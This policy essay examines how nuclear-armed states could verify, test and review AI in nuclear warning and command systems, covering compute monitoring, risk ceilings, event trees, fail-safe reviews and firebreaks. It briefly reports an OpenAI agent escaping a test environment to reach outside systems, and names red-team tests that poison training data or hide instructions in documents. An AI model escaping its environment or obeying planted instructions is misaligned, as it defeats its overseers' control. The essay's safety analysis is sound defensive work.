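Most technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns the huge data centres that train the most advanced models. These have physical features that inspectors can look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test with satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that size.

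Smaller sites are much harder to detect. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively hides its facilities, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 chips or more.

Nuclear warning needs far less than that. The 13-billion-parameter language model from the earlier comparison of definitions would take about 8 × 10²² operations to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100 chips could train it in about 23 days. A single chip could then run the model. The state could also copy a published model instead of training its own.

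Monitoring computing power could therefore detect a large programme to train military models but would miss a small tool in a warning centre. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They think security features in chips and devices that intercept data between chips might also work on a smaller scale, but only for advanced models that nobody can run outside the monitored hardware.

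### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal things that no device records. A duty officer could tell an interviewer that everyone relies on the AI summary after midnight, even though the centre has a separate radar display. An engineer could report that managers removed a program before an inspection. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, with precedents in other fields, but cannot say how effective they would be. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

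A frontier AI project may employ thousands of people, while a warning centre has a much smaller staff, whom the government has vetted for loyalty. In most nuclear-armed states, anyone who described the centre's software to a foreigner would risk a long prison sentence. Reporting confidentially to a national authority would be less dangerous for staff, but rival states would then have to trust that authority.

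Spies and intercepted communications can help verify compliance without the other state's permission. But a government that learns of a violation this way may be unable to prove it without exposing its source, and the accused state can deny it.

### How far the sceptical argument holds

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful than Lin. They accept that many ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. That is plausible for a commercial data centre, but access is what governments are least willing to give in a nuclear warning centre. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future, even to count missiles.

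Lin is therefore right about a general ban on AI in nuclear command, at least for now. No published method could give a government high confidence that its rival had no banned model anywhere in a classified network. Combining the methods would help, since a government that cheated would have to falsify its declaration, defeat the checks on its chips and keep its staff quiet. But governments would probably accept only a combination that left out the most revealing parts.

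The word "fundamentally" overstates the difficulty of verifying narrower rules. Lin argues that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code that is actually running. Attestation tries to provide evidence of what code is running, and its problems are in engineering and trust, which may become easier with time. Requirements are also easier to check than prohibitions, and two governments that allowed visits could already check some requirements by demonstration.

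### Pledges and confidence-building measures

How much verification a rule needs depends on what a state could gain by breaking it. Lin is mainly concerned with AI that could help one country destroy another's nuclear forces, for example by finding its submarines. A state that secretly kept such a system while its rival gave its own up could gain a decisive advantage, so neither would accept a limit without strong proof that the other was complying.

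A pledge can work without inspections if it protects each state from its own mistakes, because each then has its own reason to keep it. The United States is safer if its officers see satellite and radar reports separately, whether or not Russia has the same rule. A government that cheated would gain little, perhaps a minute of decision time, and would lose a safeguard against false alarms. This reasoning fails if commanders value the extra minute more than the safeguard, which is possible in a country whose missiles could be destroyed on the ground.

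Lin also supports measures short of a treaty, recommending that states restrain their own riskier uses of AI and welcoming informal talks among experts from the nuclear powers. Su and colleagues found that every military AI initiative they compared calls for states to hold dialogue and share knowledge through official and unofficial channels. Governments could start by describing how a nuclear alarm moves from the sensors to the leader, without identifying the equipment. They could also notify each other when they start using a major new warning system, invite visitors to a demonstration, and agree to report software failures that cause visible military activity.

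Each of these steps would reduce a particular misunderstanding. For example, a quick report of a software error through the new US–China incident channel would be useful even if neither country had inspected the other's software. A recipient that suspected a trick would find the report less convincing, so the two governments would have to use the channel for small incidents before they needed it for a large one.

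Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing information about complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Rivals would therefore find it easier to share a simple safety procedure, such as having officers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, than the code of a warning system.

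History also gives reasons for caution. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and violated it with a large secret weapons programme. The end of New START shows that governments can fail to agree on even a one-year extension of limits when they can count each other's silos from space. In September 2025, the Kremlin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently gave no formal reply before the deadline. According to RFE/RL's *New START* (2026), a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that no informal agreement existed.

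Unverified pledges about AI would be even easier to abandon, and they could do harm if a government became less vigilant because of one. A government can limit that risk by not relying on its rival's promise for anything essential. For instance, it can welcome a Russian or Chinese pledge to keep sensor reports separate and still plan for a false alarm on the other side.

Governments could also verify physical changes to nuclear forces that make AI errors less dangerous. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would have no need to launch on warning. Storing warheads apart from their missiles would have a similar effect, since a mistaken AI summary could not then lead to the launch of those weapons within minutes. The Menzingen experiment tested methods for confirming this kind of separation. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "Cooperative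 Technical Means", under which states would help one another count launchers and bombers from space without sending inspectors. Satellites could not confirm that a missile in a closed silo had no warhead, so verifying separation would still require some visits. Separation would also be a much larger concession than a rule about software, and governments that depend on being able to launch quickly would probably refuse it.

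## How safety could be tested and reviewed inside each state

A government that tests its own nuclear warning software can read the code, study the sensor data and watch its officers at work, none of which it would allow a foreign inspector to do. It also gains from finding a fault whether or not its rivals look for theirs. It still has to decide how safe the system must be and find out whether it meets that standard.

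### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that nuclear-armed states agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a set figure, such as one in 10,000,000 per year. This would quantify the broader goal that AI should not make nuclear war more likely.

The idea comes from the regulation of American nuclear reactors. Regulators at first required particular features, such as backup safety systems, without considering how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study calculated those probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded the work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation. The commission illustrates the approach with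 a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the designer choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device.

A ceiling on launch risk would apply equally to a system that runs on floppy disks and one that uses the newest language model, so states would not have to agree on what counts as AI. It would also cover the people involved, so if officers tended to believe false warnings, the system's calculated risk would rise.

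The standard is very demanding because it covers the whole system. The American command system has more than 200 component systems. If 200 of them could each start a path to an accidental launch, and the allowed risk were split equally among them, each one's risk would have to stay below one in two billion per year. The list of systems is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that the fullest descriptions still leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors.

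Those other networks may matter most. Shanahan (2026) argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the gravest risks may come from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from AI with authority over weapons. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was being used for ordinary intelligence work. A similar report could reach a president during a nuclear crisis without passing through any program covered by a nuclear safety test.

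Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on safety objectives first and then bring in other states through the P5 process, the NPT and the REAIM summits. A state whose system exceeded the ceiling would have to remove a risky use of AI or add safeguards. Either change could take away some of the minutes the AI had saved. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted such a ceiling.

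### Thirty million years of trials

A simple calculation shows why no government could prove by trial alone that it met the ceiling. Suppose that a command system has a probability *p* of launching by accident in any year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* years without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, testers need a run of accident-free years so long that a system with rate *p* would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

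(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that a system meets a ceiling of one accident per ten million system-years would take about 30 million system-years of trials without an accident. A single accident during the trials would raise the requirement to about 47 million.

By comparison, the nine nuclear-armed states have run their command systems for only roughly 500 years in total, with no known accidental launch. By the same formula, this rules out only rates above about 3/500 per state per year, or one in 170. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is too short to show that.

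Computers can run trials much faster than real time. If a language model takes ten seconds to summarise a simulated alarm, 1,000 copies could work through 30 million alarms in about three and a half days. But those trials are useful only if the simulated alarms resemble real ones. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, that each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, and that peacetime data differs from crisis data. Engineers also have to imagine a failure before they can simulate it. In 1979, an attack simulation leaked onto NORAD's live screens, a failure that a test programme written the year before would probably not have included.

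### Breaking the risk into steps

Reactor engineers also cannot observe a reactor for a million years to learn how often a rare accident happens, so they divide the accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. A fault tree works back from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

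Saltini and Pan outline an event tree for an AI system that hallucinates a threat. A backup system might correct the data automatically, or operators might check the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false threat moves up the chain of command and becomes the basis for strike recommendations. The table uses invented numbers for a similar sequence. It assumes one false report a year, which is not extreme, since the United States had at least four serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

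| Safeguard | Chance that it fails | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check against a second sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The duty officer | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| The conference of senior officials and the president | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The yearly risk of a launch from this cause is 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten million. Testers would need about 3,600 trials instead of 30 million. The 600 trials that involve people would be slow, but a large military could run them.

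The tree also shows where improvement would help most. West Point cadets gave up their own answer for an AI's wrong one in about 8 per cent of trials. If duty officers did the same, the risk in the table would be eight times higher, and engineers would have to make the automatic check eight times more reliable to compensate.

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the same model filters the radar data, writes the officer's summary and prepares the briefing for the conference. If one false report in 10,000 triggers a flaw that defeats all three safeguards, the risk is about one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the ceiling, even though every safeguard passed its own test. Testers would again need 30 million trials to show that such shared flaws are rare enough.

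Saltini and Pan recognise part of this problem and, like reactor regulators, recommend layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail at the same time. They add that early regulators relied on layers alone, which worked less well than combining them with probability calculations.

Test results also become less useful when a model changes. In joint principles with its Canadian and American counterparts, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) counts the ability to retrain AI on new information as an advantage for civil nuclear work. In a warning centre, retraining could also cause problems, because the new version may behave differently in cases that the old one handled well. The military could stop retraining the model, but the model's training data would then not cover a rival's newer missiles.

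Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the methods are weakest on people and organisations, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence or may decide that even one in ten million is too high. If all nine states were at that ceiling, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere in the next century would be about one in 11,000. Saltini and Pan still think trying to calculate the risk would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

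Estimating the risk would be useful, though mainly for comparing designs. An event tree can show that one arrangement of sensors, software and officers is riskier than another, even when nobody trusts the estimate for either. A government that announced it had met the risk ceiling would be claiming much more than its tests could support.

### What Strategic Command already measures

The US military already measures the reliability of some parts of its nuclear command system. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a June 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which the Nautilus Institute, a research group that Hayes directs, obtained under freedom of information law. Under the instruction, the armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and complete every step in time. Where feasible, missile flight tests begin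 with an exercise message, so that they cover everything from transmission to the release of the weapon. The services report their methods and results every year. STRATCOM also grades the radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos, rating 99 per cent connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

These figures estimate whether a real order would get through, which is the "always" half of the "always/never" requirement. Hayes notes that the calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes a valid order. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm and the crews carried it out correctly, the launch would count as a success. The ceiling that Saltini and Pan propose concerns the "never" half, for which the instruction contains no comparable figure.

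Even the "always" figures do not yield a single estimate. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, which gives a combined figure of 76.5 per cent. But STRATCOM leaves out crew performance when it calculates the weapon's reliability. Each service may also choose its own method for estimating it, which makes the results hard to compare.

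The instruction contains no measures for AI, such as how often a model raises a false alarm or how it responds to deliberately misleading data, though STRATCOM may have added some since 2020. STRATCOM removed the required numbers of tests and the confidence levels before releasing the document, so outsiders cannot judge the strength of the evidence behind the percentages.

One of its rules requires a service that cannot run enough tests to apply in writing for a waiver, stating the risk it is taking and how it will reduce that risk. This rule would suit AI well because it would leave a signed record of every program that entered service without adequate testing.

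Hayes is sceptical of such estimates. In 1987 Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, argued that communications in a nuclear war would depend on too many unknowns for a single probability to mean much. Satellites would lose their ground stations, aircraft would fly in and out of range, and backup batteries would run down. Hayes fears that precise percentages give commanders false confidence and could make a president readier to use nuclear weapons. The fear about a president is speculative, because Hayes offers no case in which the figures influenced one. The concern about false confidence also applies to any launch-risk ceiling, since officials who believed they had met it might add AI more freely.

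Carter's argument is less of a problem for estimating the risk from false alarms, because it concerns equipment under nuclear attack. A false alarm in peacetime happens while the sensors and radios are intact, and engineers can test intact equipment.

Past reliability is also a poor guide to what will happen when engineers replace old parts. General John Hyten, then commander of STRATCOM, told senators in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, but that he could not effectively explain why the system was so reliable. If commanders do not know which features of the old system kept it safe, modernisation could remove one by accident.

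### A framework for testing AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes tests for the problems that the STRATCOM instruction leaves out. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts when given the kind of data it would handle in service, much of which is secret. They would also watch operators use the model in conditions close to real duty, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would then attack the system, for example by planting false examples in its training data or hiding instructions in the documents it reads, to see how the model and its operators respond.

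Tests with tired operators would be closer to the conditions of real duty than the published experiments were, though they could not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

The memo calls for five bodies to write the framework, including STRATCOM, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it, with the strictest oversight for uses in which a failure could directly cause escalation. A model that simulates how warheads age would face a lighter review, intended mainly to prevent leaks of weapons data.

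More than 60 specialists reached similar conclusions at a meeting in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), describes AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A general certificate of quality is therefore a poor guide to how a model would perform in a particular job. In Payne's war games, for example, GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under a deadline. The specialists wanted the government to test each use separately, and to test the person and the model as a team.

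All this would slow the adoption of AI. Each new use would have to wait for secret test data, testers with security clearances and crews who could be spared from duty, and some tests might have to be repeated after each update from a supplier. The Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026, by contrast, aims to speed up adoption across the military. One panellist at the February meeting defended slowness for a different reason, arguing that delays in responding to a crisis leave time for diplomacy.

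There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted the framework. The memo also recommended that DARPA and the AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the modernisation of the arsenal. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress gave the council more authority over missile and aircraft programmes. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* still lists its members as five senior Pentagon officials and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, so neither body appears to have gained a seat.

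The Pentagon may have time to catch up on testing before commanders depend on AI in nuclear operations. In June 2026, two analysts told War on the Rocks that putting AI into these operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for the time being, although work had not stopped. However, the lack of urgency also makes it harder to get money and staff for the tests.

### Fail-safe reviews

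Tests of individual programs miss any that nobody thought to submit. A fail-safe review examines the whole nuclear enterprise for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. The term "fail safe" entered nuclear operations in the 1950s. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, quotes a 1958 Air Force memorandum on bombers that would take off on a warning but continue to their targets only if specifically ordered to, so the attack would not happen if communications failed.

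Berghofer knows of only one nuclear-armed state, the United States, that has carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent commission carried out the first between 1990 and 1992. Few public traces of it remain, but it led to at least one physical change, when the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident missiles in the late 1990s. Congress required a second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, this second review was to cover the weapons, the command system and the systems that warn of attack.

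The second review ended shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025, so any changes it called for depended on the new administration. By that October, Berghofer reports, the administration had not said publicly what the review found or what it would do about the findings, and had probably not briefed Congress. Outsiders do not know what the reviewers concluded about AI, if anything.

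The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. It argues that AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The Rome appeal of July 2026 also called for fail-safe reviews, and the European Leadership Network's commentary on it, *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), proposes that reviewers ask whether anyone could corrupt an AI system's data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. A 2024 self-assessment framework from the same network includes a question about what tools reviewers use to simulate cyberattacks on new technology in the command system.

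Reviewers with wide access could find software that no list of nuclear systems includes, such as an office program that officers have begun using to summarise messages. They would have to interview staff as well as inspect equipment. They would also have to repeat the review, because one finished in 2024 could not have examined models released in 2026.

Governments would have to organise these reviews themselves. Both American reviews used people from outside the nuclear forces with access to classified information. This made the reviews more impartial but also let more people learn the system's weak points. A review's recommendations might slow down a duty officer even if the review itself does not. The Trident devices, for example, added a step to a launch.

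France and Britain have related arrangements. The French defence code describes a system of government control that separates the chain responsible for security from the chain that carries out orders. The government reports to parliament on this system. French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" and argue that their approach would not transfer to other countries. Britain has a secretive group that appears to audit its nuclear deterrent for vulnerabilities. Berghofer considers both countries' safeguards strong, but there is little public information about how either deals with AI.

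Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese have gone further than official ones. On 9 and 10 November 2026, former US officials met Chinese experts in Beijing for the third round of a dialogue on nuclear fail-safe. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*, they worked on principles for conducting fail-safe reviews and compared views on the risks of AI. They took part in a personal capacity, so neither government has committed itself. But the format suits a secret subject, because two states can agree on how to conduct a review without sharing their findings.

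### Firebreaks

Even a good review will miss some faults, and a firebreak limits the damage they can do. Kimball uses "firebreak" to mean automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, while others use it for barriers at earlier points.

One kind of safeguard restricts what an AI tool can reach. After an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and accessed outside systems, the European Leadership Network called for layers of firebreaks to keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their authorised role. It acknowledged that the escape did not show a language model could break into a nuclear command system. In a warning centre, such a barrier might be a one-way data link that sends sensor reports to a model but does not connect it to the network used to raise alert levels. An officer who agreed with the model would have to enter the alert by hand,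 which would take perhaps half a minute.

The February 2026 meeting discussed "function creep", in which a tool moves gradually from a harmless job to a dangerous one. The US Air Force wants an AI interface to its maintenance data on Minuteman missiles. Commanders might start using it to see which missiles were ready to fire, and later to help choose among strike options. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that each such change should require a new review, new tests and new authorisation. A defence ministry could introduce that rule on its own, and it would take no time in a crisis, though it would prevent officers from improvising with a useful tool.

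An automatic barrier close to the launch decision would be harder for militaries to accept, because wrongly blocking a real order would violate the "always" requirement. Designers could reduce that danger by blocking only commands that come from software, so a person could still send the same command. The barrier would also be relatively easy to test, because engineers can send it forbidden commands thousands of times without having to guess how often a rare crisis will occur.

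Firebreaks do little against the danger that Shanahan describes. An officer who believes a false summary will enter the alert by hand, and the barrier will let it through because a person sent it. A safeguard against this would have to act on information as well as commands. For example, it could block any increase in the alert level until the officer has opened the separate satellite and radar reports. The officer might open the reports without reading them, but the evidence would at least be on the screen.

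No published design is ready for use. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are developing a set of specific options and plan to test them in tabletop exercises. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, they will first assess whether the options suit the United States and then consult experts on other countries' nuclear operations. This consultation may change the designs considerably, because warning times differ between countries. An extra half-minute is a small part of the warning time for a Russian missile fired at the United States, but it could be all the time Pakistan has to judge a missile from India.
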